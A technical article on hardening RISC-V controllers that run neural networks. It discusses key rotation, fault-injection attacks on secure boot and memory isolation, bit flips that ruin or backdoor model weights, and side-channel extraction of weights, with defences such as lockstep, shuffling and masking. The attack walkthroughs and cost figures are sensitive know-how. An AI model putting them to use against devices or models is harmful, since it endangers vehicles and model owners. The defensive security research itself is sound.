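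If a radiation upset crashes a good update on its first start, a loader that gives up after one attempt will reject the update. Three attempts are a reasonable limit, with a full power-off between them because cutting the power also ends a latch-up. The PIC64-HPSC has more ways to recover than a small controller because it has a supervising core and a separate data port for emergency access.

### Changing keys over a long mission

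A satellite may outlast its signing keys and the people who guard them. A 15-year mission that changes its signing key every five years needs three keys, plus a spare in case one leaks. The factory has to put all four public keys, or their hashes, in the fuses, and the owner should store the private keys in different places.

Revoking a key disables everything signed with it, including the fallback program. Before revoking the old key, the operator has to send new manifests and signatures for both slots and the fallback, then start each program once. The upload takes only seconds because the programs do not change.

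The keys that authenticate radio commands need a separate plan, because an attacker who has them can send commands without modifying the firmware. The operator can send a new command key encrypted under a key reserved for that purpose. The satellite should accept both the old and new keys until a command under the new one succeeds, then erase the old one. The operator should first change the key soon after launch, because many people handled the satellite on the ground.

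## Defending boot, isolation and weights against fault injection

Radiation causes errors at random, but an attacker who holds the device can cause them deliberately, time them to hit one instruction, and keep trying until one attempt works. The equipment can be cheap. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it costs 50 to 600 US dollars for disturbing a clock or supply voltage, 4,000 to over 10,000 for electromagnetic pulses, and 500 to over 50,000 for lasers, which can flip individual bits.

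### Skipped instructions and corrupted data

Signals passing through logic gates must settle before the next clock tick stores them in registers. If a tick comes early, or a drop in voltage slows the gates, a register may store a wrong value. Engineers usually describe the effect on software with one of two fault models. Either the core skips an instruction, or the instruction runs but some data is wrong.

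| Target | Skipped instruction | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
| Signature comparison | The core misses the jump to the error handler and starts a forged image | The stored result changes from "invalid" to "valid" |
| PMP update | The previous task's rules stay in force | A rule grants more access or covers the wrong region |
| Weight | A multiplication is missing, which affects one picture | Answers may be wrong until the firmware repairs the weight |

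If the loader records a valid signature as 1 and an invalid one as 0, a single flipped bit is enough to start a forged image. The loader can instead use 0xA5A5A5A5 and 0x5A5A5A5A, which differ in all 32 bits, and treat every other value as an attack. To guard against skipped instructions, developers should make the loader check the result twice and arrange the code so that a missed jump leads to the error handler. They should also inspect the compiled program, because compilers often delete a second check as redundant.

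Real faults do not always fit these models. Boulifa, Chehab and colleagues (*Future Result Capture*, 2026) disturbed the clock and voltage of the SiFe FE310, a commercial RISC-V microcontroller, and found that an instruction sometimes stored the result of the next one. When the next one was a do-nothing instruction, the first instruction's register received zero, because RISC-V encodes "do nothing" as an addition that produces zero. Many comparison functions return zero when two values match, so padding a signature check with do-nothing instructions could weaken it. One disturbance also skipped or corrupted several later instructions, so a defence that assumes a single fault may not be enough.

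### When a task inherits the previous task's permissions

PMP separates two tasks only if the firmware's register writes take effect at each switch. In *Bypassing Isolated Execution on RISC-V*, Nashimoto, Suzuki and colleagues (2022) built a test TEE in which a victim program held an encryption key. The attacker's program called the victim, and the researchers disturbed the clock as the monitor switched back. The core skipped one PMP write, so the attacker's program kept access to the victim's memory and read the key.

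The attacker needs the target device, an identical chip to practise on, and a user-mode program on the target that can call the victim. They must also know the TEE's code and the addresses in its PMP rules. A customer who can install applications on a controller with an open-source TEE might meet all these conditions.

The researchers also attacked Keystone on a commercial SiFive chip, this time with electromagnetic pulses. With the best settings, an ordinary program read the enclave's memory in 33 to 42 per cent of attempts. However, they had modified Keystone's monitor to signal when to inject the fault, and a real attacker would have to find that moment without the signal.

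Nashimoto and colleagues did not report the attack to TEE developers, partly because of such obstacles and partly because TEEs do not focus on invasive physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for TEE designers, but the owner of a vehicle controller still has to deal with attackers with physical access to the device.

The test TEE came in two versions. One rewrites all the PMP entries at every switch. When it switches from the victim's program to the attacker's, it overwrites the entry for the victim's memory with one for the attacker's. If that write fails, the attacker's program gains access to the victim's memory but loses access to its own, including its stack. The other version has fixed entries for each program and switches only their permissions. If a write fails there, the attacker's program gains access to the victim's memory and keeps its existing access. Nashimoto and colleagues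 therefore consider rewriting the entries safer.

Their measured success rates do not support that ranking. At the settings they list, up to ten of ten attacks succeeded on the rewriting version, compared with at most two of ten on the switching version. But they had tuned the fault on the type of instruction they needed to skip in the rewriting version, so the comparison is not fair.

The example controller switches permissions. When it changes from inference to communications, it writes two registers, and a failed write has these effects:

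| Failed write | What the communications task keeps | What it lacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pmpcfg0 | Read access to the weights and picture | Its own code | It faults on its first instruction |
| pmpcfg1 | Read and write access to the arena and results | Its own data | An attacker who avoids the stack can change activations and labels |

The weights are safe here only because their rule shares a register with the rule for the communications code. In the ten-entry table for Smepmp, three locked rules come first, which leaves the weights rule in pmpcfg0 but moves the communications code's rule to pmpcfg1. If the write to pmpcfg0 fails, the communications task runs normally and can read the weights.

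The regions do not overlap, so developers can reorder the unlocked rules at no cost:

- **pmpcfg0:** the three locked rules and the communications data
- **pmpcfg1:** the weights, both code regions and the arena
- **pmpcfg2:** the picture and the results

A single failed write then cannot expose the weights or activations, but it could still expose the picture or let the task change a label. The firmware should also write each register twice, then read it back and check the value. Nashimoto and colleagues point out that repetition stops a single skip but not an attacker who can skip several instructions. Random delays only increase the number of attempts the attacker needs.

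### Why results differ between cores

In *Exploring Fault Injection Attacks on CVA6 PMP Configuration Flow*, Quénéhervé, Pensec and colleagues (2024) disturbed the clock of CVA6, a larger RISC-V core, while it was setting up PMP. The faults changed the PMP registers in several ways, and an attacker could produce a given effect with high probability. By adding error-correcting circuits, they traced many of the effects to single flipped bits in the instruction decode stage.

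A flip in that stage can have the same effect as a skipped instruction. The instruction that writes pmpcfg0 contains the register's address, 0x3A0. If the address's lowest bit flips, the core writes to 0x3A1, which is pmpcfg1. The firmware's next instruction then overwrites pmpcfg1 with the correct value, leaving the old value in pmpcfg0 as the only error. Error correction on the PMP registers would not detect this, because every register holds a value that the core wrote normally.

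Van Dijk (2024), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Trusted Execution for RISC-V Cores*, ran the same clock attack on different cores with nearly identical firmware and got very different results. He also confirmed that TEEs on RISC-V are generally vulnerable to faults in the instructions that access CSRs. A TEE that resisted attack on one chip may therefore fail on another, so buyers should ask for test results from the exact chip they plan to use.

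The same caution applies to the results of Quénéhervé and colleagues, and to those of Nashimoto and colleagues for their test TEE, because both groups used programmable chips. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification*, OpenTitan's developers do not test fault injection on such chips because the results often do not carry over to the manufactured chip. The Keystone attack is stronger evidence that the problem affects real products.

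### Making a jump depend on the PMP rules

Nashimoto and colleagues propose a software defence that does not need an explicit check, which an attacker could skip. When developers build the firmware, a tool combines each program's start address with a hash of the PMP settings that the program should have:

masked address = start address XOR hash(correct PMP settings)

At run time, the monitor sets the PMP registers, hashes their actual contents, and XORs the hash with a value stored in the firmware to recover the address. Suppose the communications code starts at 0x20030000 and its correct settings hash to 0x5C1E93A7. The firmware stores the XOR of the two, 0x7C1D93A7. If a PMP write fails and the settings hash to 0x1B70C42E instead, the monitor calculates 0x676D5789. The controller has no memory at that address, so the jump causes a fault.

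The test TEE has ten PMP registers, and an attacker could skip any combination of writes to them, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. The build tool can try them all and choose another hash function if any case leads into the program's code. A randomly chosen function passes this test about 98 per cent of the time.

| Operation on the test TEE | Time |
|---|---|
| Hash for the masked jump | 127.75 µs |
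| Task switch, rewriting all entries | 153.27 µs |
| Task switch, switching permissions | 110.97 µs |

On the 65 MHz test core, the hash makes a switch take 1.8 or 2.2 times as long, but it uses only about 1.3 per cent of a 10-millisecond time slot. At 100 MHz the hash should take about 83 microseconds. Hashing would then use 0.5 per cent of the core's time with two switches per frame at 30 frames a second, and 8 per cent at 1,000 switches a second.

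A fault may also corrupt the address and send the core to a random location. The attacker's program in the test TEE occupies 64 KiB of a 4 GiB address space, so a random jump has a 1 in 65,536 chance of landing in it. An attacker who could try once a second would succeed after about 18 hours on average, so the device also has to limit the number of attempts.

Nashimoto and colleagues had not built the complete defence or tested it against attacks. The defence also needs addresses that developers know in advance. In Keystone, it would protect the point where an enclave starts but not the point where the enclave resumes after an interruption.

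### Keeping a protected copy of the rules

*The PMP Snapshot Engine* (Larmann, Aljuffri et al., 2026) describes a hardware alternative. A small SRAM stores the complete PMP settings for each task, and the engine loads them into all the registers in one cycle. While user-mode code runs, the engine constantly compares the registers with the stored copy and raises an alarm if they differ.

The stored copy needs protection too, so the engine arranges its bits in a grid and adds parity bits, which record whether each row and column has an odd (1) or even (0) number of ones. A small grid shows the principle:

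| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Row parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the first bit of row 1 flips, the checks for row 1 and column 1 fail. If the second bit of row 1 also flips, row 1 passes again, but columns 1 and 2 fail. If the first two bits of row 2 flip as well, every affected row and column contains two flips, and all the checks pass. Four flipped data bits go undetected only if they form the corners of a rectangle. Of the 1,820 possible sets of four data bits in this grid, 36 form rectangles. For the 640 bits that describe 16 PMP regions, about one set of four in 70,000 does.

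The bit in the bottom right corner checks the parity bits themselves. Without it, flipping one data bit together with its row and column parity bits would go undetected. Larmann and colleagues state that their basic version detects any three flips, but the size they give, 691 bits including parity, is too small to include a corner bit.

They also propose counting the ones in each column modulo 4, and calculate that an attacker would then need at least eight flips. But the rectangle in the example still passes, because columns 1 and 2 each lose a one and gain another. These gaps matter mainly when an attacker can target individual bits.

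In 100,000 simulated trials with random faults, a program without the engine reached another task's data 3.3 per cent of the time. With the engine, no attempt succeeded. Faults in the stored copy succeeded in 3.4 per cent of trials without parity and in none with it. The engine therefore works well against simulated random faults, but nobody appears to have published an attack on a manufactured version.

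The engine with parity makes a core with 16 PMP regions 11.7 per cent larger, though this figure partly relies on an estimate of the SRAM's size. The engine also reduces the time to load the PMP settings from 283 cycles to 12, and the time for a complete task switch from 757 cycles to 486.

### Running every instruction twice

Lockstep can detect faults anywhere in the core. Ibex's *Security Features* describes an optional lockstep core that runs slightly behind the main one. The delay helps protect against clock disturbances because a single disturbance hits the two cores while they are running different instructions. The register file and instruction cache have error-detecting codes instead of a second copy.

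Lockstep only helps if it stays on. Ibex once controlled it with a single bit, so an attacker who permanently forced that bit to zero would have needed only one more fault to complete the attack. Pascal Nasahl's *Harden lockstep enable against FI* (2024) replaced the bit with a four-bit signal. In his first version, the comparison ran only if the signal matched the pattern for "on", so flipping one bit would still have disabled it. A reviewer noticed this, and the comparison now runs unless the signal matches the pattern for "off".

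Researchers later found another weakness, in Ibex's register file. *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues, 2024) fixes it and proves that the fix works. Buyers should also check that a chip has lockstep and that it is enabled. Antmicro's *Dual-core Lockstep in VeeR EL2* (2026) describes similar protection for VeeR EL2, another open-source RISC-V core, where it is off by default.

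Faultless, a modification of the VeeR EH1 core, runs each instruction twice on the same core instead of using a second one. It can do this because VeeR EH1 is superscalar, meaning it can start more than one instruction per cycle. Existing programs work without recompilation, and software can turn the protection on and off. On the example controller, a 20-millisecond inference would take 26 to 36 milliseconds with protection on, which could be too slow for 30 frames a second. Turning it on only for signature checks and task switches would add much less time. Single-issue cores, which start one instruction at a time, cannot use this method.

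The table compares the costs. The figures for duplicate registers and the clock detector come from Larmann and colleagues.

| Defence | Main protection | Main gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate PMP registers | Corrupted registers | Skipped writes | 6.4% more core area |
| Clock glitch detector | Disturbed clock | Registers corrupted in other ways | 0.47% more area |
| Hash-masked jump | Skipped and corrupted PMP writes | Random jumps | Task switches take 1.8–2.2 times as long |
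| PMP Snapshot Engine | The same, plus corruption while a task runs | Carefully chosen bit patterns | 11.7% more core area |
| Lockstep | Errors in one core | The same error in both cores; memory | Nearly a second core |
| Faultless | Errors in one of two executions | The same error in both executions | About 3% more logic; 32–79% slower while on |

For a new vehicle controller, lockstep is the best choice because it also protects the signature check and the inference code. In the OpenTitan chip discussed earlier, a second Ibex would add about 2 per cent to the total area. The owner of an existing chip has to rely on software and should start by reordering the PMP rules and repeating the writes.

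### CHERI when its own data is wrong

CHERI prevents a parser from writing past the end of a buffer because each capability includes the buffer's limits. A fault can change those limits. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) used an emulator to flip bits in capability metadata and, in other tests, to make the processor skip the check before a write.

In an emulator, one or two faults were enough for each of four attacks: overflowing a buffer, redirecting a program's control flow, changing important data without redirecting control flow, and using memory after it was freed. These counts are minimums, because an emulator can place a fault perfectly and a real attacker usually cannot. The tests used a general CHERI design for RISC-V, so they do not show how many faults an attack on CHERIoT would need.

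CHERI still makes attacks harder. Every attack in the study needed at least one fault, whereas on an ordinary processor the software bug alone may be enough. To redirect a program, the attacker also had to find a valid capability or use a second fault to restore the tag that marks one as valid. Schreyer recommends error-correcting codes for memory that holds capabilities, authentication codes for the capabilities' fields, and repeated checks.

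### How few flipped bits can ruin a network

Most random bit flips in a network's weights do little harm, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan attacked ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights contain 93 million bits. They repeatedly flipped the bit that would increase the network's error most. After 13 flips, accuracy had fallen from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

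Later attacks needed even fewer flips on networks with floating-point weights. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar reduced a classifier's accuracy from 80 to 0.1 per cent with one flip in a graphics card's memory. They used Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. That year, Xiang Li and colleagues also showed that one flip can plant a hidden trigger in a network while leaving its ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

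The number format explains much of the difference. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point number can multiply it by 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by only 128 steps. The example controller's integer weights are therefore harder to ruin with one flip, although a few well-chosen flips may still ruin them.

The attacker in the 2019 study needed the weights to choose which bits to flip, so keeping the weights secret also helps protect them from sabotage. Rowhammer affects DRAM, the type of memory used in computers and graphics cards, but the example controller has no DRAM. It stores its weights in flash, where disturbing a read is easier than changing a stored bit. The firmware therefore has to check for both lasting changes to the stored weights and wrong values that exist only during one inference.

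### Checking weights while the network runs

At run time, the firmware can reuse the 64 block digests from secure boot to check the weights. With the hash accelerator, checking one 4 KiB block takes about 0.45 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, checking one block per frame uses 1.4 per cent of the time and covers all the weights every 2.1 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 59 metres in that time, so a vehicle also needs a faster check.

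A checksum that adds up the weights takes about 3 milliseconds, assuming four cycles for each four-byte word. It detects any single bit flip but misses changes that cancel out, such as −128 in one weight (3 to −125) and +128 in another (−100 to 28). A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the data as a long polynomial and stores the remainder after a division, detects this case and misses about one in four billion random changes. Neither replaces a signed digest, because anyone who can rewrite the weights and the stored checksum can make them match.

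The firmware can also check the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 4 and 5, and two outputs:

- output 1 = 2 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 13
- output 2 = 3 × 4 − 1 × 5 = 7

The outputs add up to 20. For each input, the firmware stores the sum of its weights, here 2 + 3 = 5 and 1 − 1 = 0. Multiplying these sums by the inputs gives 5 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 20, which matches the total of the outputs. If the weight 3 becomes −125, the outputs add up to −492 and the check fails. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham proposed this method for matrix calculations in 1984. It works exactly for integer networks if the firmware compares the totals before rounding them.

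This check adds as much work to each layer as one extra output would, which is 10 per cent for the example's 10-output last layer. Layers with more outputs need proportionally less extra work. The check detects skipped multiplications and wrong weights before the controller uses the label. It misses a wrong weight if the corresponding input is zero, but then the weight does not affect the result for that picture.

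| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block digests | Any lasting change to the weights | Errors during a single inference |
| CRC | Nearly all accidental changes | Someone who can also change the stored CRC |
| Layer sums | Wrong weights and arithmetic for the current picture | Errors in the picture, or in steps between layers |
| Stored pictures with known labels | Severe damage anywhere in the network | Hidden triggers and small changes |
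| Agreement between successive pictures | Faults that affect one label | Lasting changes |

The example controller should check layer sums and one block digest with every picture. Stored pictures are most useful at start-up, since each requires a full inference. For a decision such as emergency braking, waiting for two pictures to agree adds 33 milliseconds, and the owner must weigh this delay against the risk of acting on a single false label.

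### Responding to an alarm without endless resets

Detecting a fault only helps if the device responds safely. Microchip's *Dual CPU Core* describes a lockstep processor that resets after any mismatch. CHIPS Alliance's *Dual-Core Lockstep (DCLS)* leaves the response for VeeR EL2 to the company that builds the chip. A reset clears most errors from registers, but if it is the only response, an attacker can keep a vehicle controller from running by causing repeated faults, and each reset gives the attacker another attempt.

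The device should respond to different alarms differently. OpenTitan's chip, for example, separates fatal from recoverable errors. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists Ibex's major alerts, such as a lockstep mismatch, among the fatal ones. For the example controller, a suitable plan would be:

| Alarm | First response | If it keeps happening |
|---|---|---|
| Memory access fault in the communications task | Restart that task | Close the network connection for a while; inference continues |
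| Failed weight or layer check | Discard the label and run the inference again | Restore the damaged block, or switch to the non-neural controller |
| Lockstep mismatch or wrong PMP rule | Hardware moves the outputs to a safe state and resets the core | Stay in the fallback until an authorised person intervenes |

The firmware should count the alarms in each row separately. An attacker on the network can cause any number of access faults by sending malformed messages to a buggy parser. If those faults counted as tampering, the attacker could remotely force the whole vehicle into its fallback.

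For core alarms, the device needs a limit on attempts that persists through resets and power loss. The firmware should record an attempt at the start of each boot and cancel it after a minute of normal running. If the firmware waited for a failure before recording it, an attacker could cut the power first. A limit of five attempts reduces the chance that a random jump succeeds against the masked-jump defence from near certainty over several days to about 1 in 13,000.

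Once the device reaches the reset limit, it should stop resetting and stay in its fallback. The fallback needs its own processor or simple hardware, because the main core may not be able to run any code. In simulations by Larmann and colleagues, some faults set the lock bit of a PMP rule and blocked even the operating system from reaching its fault handler. A hardware timer outside the core has to detect this and take control.

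An attacker with physical access to the device can always stop it, for example by cutting a wire. The aim is to make the vehicle slow down and stop safely when that happens, without letting the attacker obtain the weights or take control. After stopping, a car can keep its model locked until a workshop has authenticated itself and inspected the controller.

Operators cannot inspect a satellite in person, so they have to release it from the fallback by radio. Its alarms usually come from radiation, so the satellite should lower its alarm count after some hours without errors. It should never erase its keys automatically, because a few particle strikes could then end the mission.

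## Limiting what timing and emissions reveal about the model

PMP and enclaves control which software can read the weights, but the processor still has to load each weight and multiply it by an input. The current the processor draws and the electromagnetic field around the chip both vary with the numbers it handles. Someone who holds the controller can measure either without reading protected memory, so the core raises no fault.

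Encrypting the flash does not stop leaks through timing and emissions, because the core can only multiply decrypted weights. Giving each device its own key doesn't stop them either, because every controller computes with the same weights, and measurements on one can expose the whole fleet's model. Nobody can get close enough to measure a satellite in orbit, but an attacker could measure an engineering model or a flight spare.

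### How a multiplication gives away a weight

A neural network spends most of its time on multiply-accumulate steps, which multiply an input by a weight and add the product to a running sum. The weights are secret, but an attacker who supplies the input images knows the inputs to the first layer. On many microcontrollers, the emitted signal rises with the number of ones in the binary value the core is handling (its Hamming weight).

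Correlation analysis tests one possible weight at a time. For each known input, the attacker calculates the product that this weight would give, counts its ones, and compares the counts with the measured signal. In this invented example, the true weight is 3:

| Input | Product and ones if the weight is 3 | Product and ones if the weight is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 11, two | 5 = 101, two | 2.1 |
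| 3 | 9 = 1001, two | 15 = 1111, four | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15 = 1111, four | 25 = 11001, three | 4.2 |
| 7 | 21 = 10101, three | 35 = 100011, three | 3.0 |

A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here the correlation is 0.996 for a weight of 3 and −0.08 for a weight of 5. Real signals contain much more noise, so the attacker needs many traces. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of traces needed.

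The method works on one weight at a time, which keeps the calculation small. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so the example controller's 250,000 weights require 64 million tests. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the second layer, and repeat the method there.

### What CSI NN recovered

In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues applied this idea to networks running on two ordinary microcontrollers, an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3. They recovered the weights, the number of layers and neurons, and each layer's activation function, which transforms a neuron's sum before passing it on.

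The activation functions were easy to tell apart by their timing. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds. Tanh and sigmoid took about 185 and 189 microseconds, and softmax took 814. Tanh and sigmoid had similar averages, but their times varied with the input in different ways.

The experiments on the 8-bit chip used about 1,000 traces per weight, and the Arm chip needed about twice as many. The recovered weights did not have to be exact, whereas an encryption key with a single wrong bit would be useless. In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, an error far too small to affect a network's performance.

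The attack became widely known as CSI NN when it was published in full in 2019. By then the researchers had also copied an image classifier that used 8-bit arithmetic, as the example controller does. The original classified 78.47 per cent of test pictures correctly and the copy 78.11 per cent. Copying the classifier took up to about 50,000 traces.

An attacker who already knows the weights can also recover the inputs, because the core multiplies each unknown input value by many known weights. Batina and colleagues recovered inputs from a single trace when the first hidden layer had at least about 40 neurons. A product that uses a public model may still reveal private pictures.

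### How PermuteV shuffles a sum

The attacker compares the same moment in many traces, assuming the core handles the same weight at that moment in every run. *PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) removes this regularity by changing the order of the loop between runs. A sum of products is the same in any order, so a core can multiply the sixth pair of numbers first in one run and the second pair first in the next.

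The design adds to Ibex a small circuit that generates a random order for a loop's steps, and new instructions that use this order to calculate memory addresses. A modified compiler inserts these instructions, so developers don't have to change their source code. The compiler can only convert loops that run a fixed number of times and whose steps do not depend on one another, apart from adding to a common total. Most loops in a neural network meet these conditions.

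A circuit that could put 1,000 steps in any order would be large, and jumping around memory would slow down chips with caches. PermuteV therefore shuffles small blocks. For 16 steps, numbered 0 to 15, and blocks of four, it works like this:

1. The circuit picks a random starting point, say step 3.
2. The core runs steps 3 to 6 in random order.
3. It continues with steps 7 to 10 and then 11 to 14, shuffling each block separately.
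4. It wraps around and finishes with steps 15, 0, 1 and 2, also in random order.

Over many runs, each step is about equally likely to occur at any of the 16 positions. Narkthong and Xu expect almost no slowdown because the loop contains no more instructions than before, but this expectation is not based on measured run times.

The design was tested on a programmable chip at 50 MHz with a 16-element dot product, which multiplies 16 inputs by 16 secret weights and adds the results. A million traces were collected from each version of the core. On the unmodified Ibex core, every weight was recovered, each with between 22 and about 1,100 traces.

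| Core | Weights recovered if the attacker knows the preceding ones | Weights recovered otherwise | Extra lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Ibex | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | – |
| PermuteV, blocks of 4 | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 4.12% |
| PermuteV, blocks of 8 | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6.42% |

Lookup tables are the basic logic elements of a programmable chip. The percentages are relative to a small test system with a few peripherals, so the increase relative to the core alone is larger.

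The attack requires the preceding weights because it relies on predicting the running sum, which includes all the earlier products. A real attacker has to recover the weights in order, and the first failure makes the predictions for the rest unreliable.

### Comparing the results with a simple estimate

If a product can occur at any of N positions, only one trace in N shows it at the moment that the attacker examines. The correlation falls to about 1/N of its previous value, so the attacker needs about N² times as many traces. For a weight that took 200 traces, shuffling over 16 positions gives:

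200 × 16² = 51,200 traces

The table applies the same factor of 256 to some of the measured weights. The results are for the attacker who knows the preceding weights.

| Weight | Plain Ibex | Estimate with shuffling | Measured, blocks of 4 | Measured, blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 213 | 55,000 | 50,000 | 5,238 |
| 2nd | 22 | 5,600 | Over 1 million | Over 1 million |
| 4th | 91 | 23,000 | 101,000 | Over 1 million |
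| 8th | 224 | 57,000 | 121,000 | 54,000 |
| 15th | 121 | 31,000 | 59,000 | 37,000 |
| 16th | 167 | 43,000 | 1,129 | 2,159 |

The estimate is close for several weights but much too low for most. It predicts that an attacker would recover all 16 within about 280,000 traces, but with blocks of eight, 12 were still unrecovered after a million. This is probably because shuffling changes the running sum as well as the timing. After two steps in random order, the sum rarely consists of the first two products, so the attacker's prediction is usually wrong.

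This also explains why the eighth weight is weak with blocks of eight. When the loop starts at the beginning, the first block always ends with the sum of the first eight products, whatever their order. The estimate describes this case, which occurs in one run out of 16.

The last weight has almost no protection from an attacker who knows the other 15, because the final total is the same in every order. With blocks of eight, an attacker recovered the first weight ten times sooner than estimated. One possible cause is the simple random number generator, which used a fixed starting value.

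### What the PermuteV test leaves open

Narkthong and Xu did not attack a full network. On the example controller, an attacker who records one trace per picture at 30 pictures a second collects a million traces in about nine hours. Surviving a million traces is therefore not enough for a vehicle that a thief can keep for months. One picture may also provide more data than one trace in the test, because a convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture and can use each weight thousands of times.

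Shuffling protects short loops less well. The number of recovered weights fell as the loops grew from 16 to 64 steps, and from 48 steps both block sizes worked equally well. Narkthong and Xu say that loops in neural networks usually have at least a few hundred steps, but many small networks contain layers that add only nine products at a time, from a 3 × 3 grid. By the simple estimate, a weight that could be recovered within 200 traces without shuffling would need 200 × 9² = 16,200 traces in such a layer, or nine minutes of pictures. In the example's last layer, which has 64 inputs, it would need about 819,000 traces, or 7.6 hours. PermuteV can shuffle up to three nested loops at once, which should help short ones, but the published attack covers only a single loop.

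The attack also targeted running sums. Batina and colleagues targeted individual products, which an attacker can do without knowing the preceding weights. A buyer should ask for a test of both kinds of attack on a complete network, with the random generator that the product will use.

Shuffling also leaves the network's structure visible. Each layer still takes as long as before, so an attacker can probably count the layers and estimate their sizes.

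### Shuffling instructions and masking values

*ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) took a more general approach a few months earlier. Its core holds the next few instructions in a buffer and randomly picks one whose inputs are ready. It protects any program without recompiling it, but it can only move instructions a short distance, and it stalls while the buffer refills after a branch.

The researchers tested shuffling on a sum of five products, again with up to a million traces. With a buffer of four instructions, the attack did not recover the fifth weight, but it narrowed each of the first four to five equally likely values. Adding random dummy instructions protected all five weights but made the program 41.8 per cent slower, compared with 13.7 per cent for shuffling alone. Shuffling alone slowed six full image networks by 9 to 13 per cent.

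Dummy instructions alone do not protect a model's weights. Ibex offers them as an option, but with it enabled, an attack recovered the weights using 10,000 to 37,000 traces. Run times still clustered into a few groups, so many traces aligned well enough to compare.

An earlier design, *BlackJack* (2023), also shuffled neural-network operations in hardware. A reproduction of the CSI NN attack against it recovered weights that produced a much less accurate network than the original.

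Masking hides the values instead of their order. Suppose the weight is 3 and the core picks the random number 200. It splits the weight into 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 if the arithmetic wraps around at 256. For an input of 5, the core calculates:

- 5 × 200 = 1,000, which wraps to 232
- 5 × 59 = 295, which wraps to 39
- 232 + 39 = 271, which wraps to 15, the same as 5 × 3

Masking splits each weight into two parts. Each part is random on its own and changes in every run, so its emissions reveal nothing about the weight. An attacker has to combine the leakage from both parts, which takes far more traces. Masking a weighted sum roughly doubles the multiplications. Activation functions are harder to mask. ReLU, for example, depends on whether the total is negative, which neither part reveals alone.

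| Defence | Slowdown | Extra lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| PermuteV | Almost none expected | 4.12–6.42% |
| ShuffleV | 13.7% on the test sum, 9–13% on full networks | 23.4% |
| ShuffleV with dummy instructions | 41.8% on the test sum | 23.0% |
| Ibex's dummy instructions alone | 37.5% on the test sum | 2.4% |
| Two masked accelerators | 3.5% reported for masked inference | 173.5% and 436.4% |

The figures for the masked accelerators come from Narkthong and Xu's summary of earlier work. These accelerators are dedicated neural-network circuits, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for a processor core.

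Masking and shuffling also work together. In *Architectural Defenses against Hardware Attacks on RISC-V cores*, Cui, Balasch and Verbauwhede added instructions for both to a RISC-V core and concluded that shuffling adds very little overhead to masking. Their masked multiplication was up to 33 times faster than before, but it uses the arithmetic of cryptography, so a neural network would need different instructions.

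On present evidence, PermuteV offers the best balance of overhead and protection for a new chip, but a full-network test still needs to confirm this. Masking is easier to justify for the keys than for the model, because the keys are small and have to stay secret for years.

### Side effects of a random order

If two lockstep cores run their steps in different random orders, their outputs will differ at once and the comparison will report a fault. Both cores therefore need the same random numbers, with the second core's copy delayed by as many cycles as the core itself. If the shared generator fails and repeats one step while leaving out another, both cores calculate the same wrong sum, so the comparison misses the error. The layer-sum check would catch it, but would not detect a generator stuck on one value, which leaves the answers correct but removes the protection. The chip therefore also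 needs a test of the generator itself.

PermuteV runs the same number of instructions each time, so its timing should stay constant if every memory access takes equally long. Caches or slow external memory could make it vary. ShuffleV's run time varies slightly, and software can turn the shuffling off for interrupts and other urgent work. Developers need a setting that repeats a particular execution order for debugging, but production devices should not accept it, because an attacker could use it to stop the shuffling.

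**Floating-point sums.** Rounding makes a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Differences in a network are usually much smaller, but a picture on the border between two classes could get different labels in different runs. The example controller avoids this by using 8-bit integers. A 32-bit total can hold over 131,000 of their products without overflowing, and the result is the same in every order.

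### What other programs can observe on larger cores

The attacks described so far require equipment next to the chip, but on processors that run Linux, an unprivileged program can observe others through the hardware they share. The most important example is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used code and data. A program can time an access to tell whether the item was already in the cache, and sometimes whether another program put it there.

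In 2023, Gerlach, Weber and colleagues, in *A Security RISC*, examined two commercial 64-bit cores, the T-Head C906 and the SiFive U74. They reproduced known cache attacks and found three new ones:

| Attack | What the program observes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flush+Fault | Whether another program recently ran a piece of shared code | Recovered about 2,046 of the 2,048 bits of an RSA key from an old software library |
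| Cache+Time | Whether another program uses a chosen line (a small block) of the instruction cache, judged by how long it runs | Empties the whole instruction cache, then exploits the core's early fetching of instructions; works even if the two programs share no memory |
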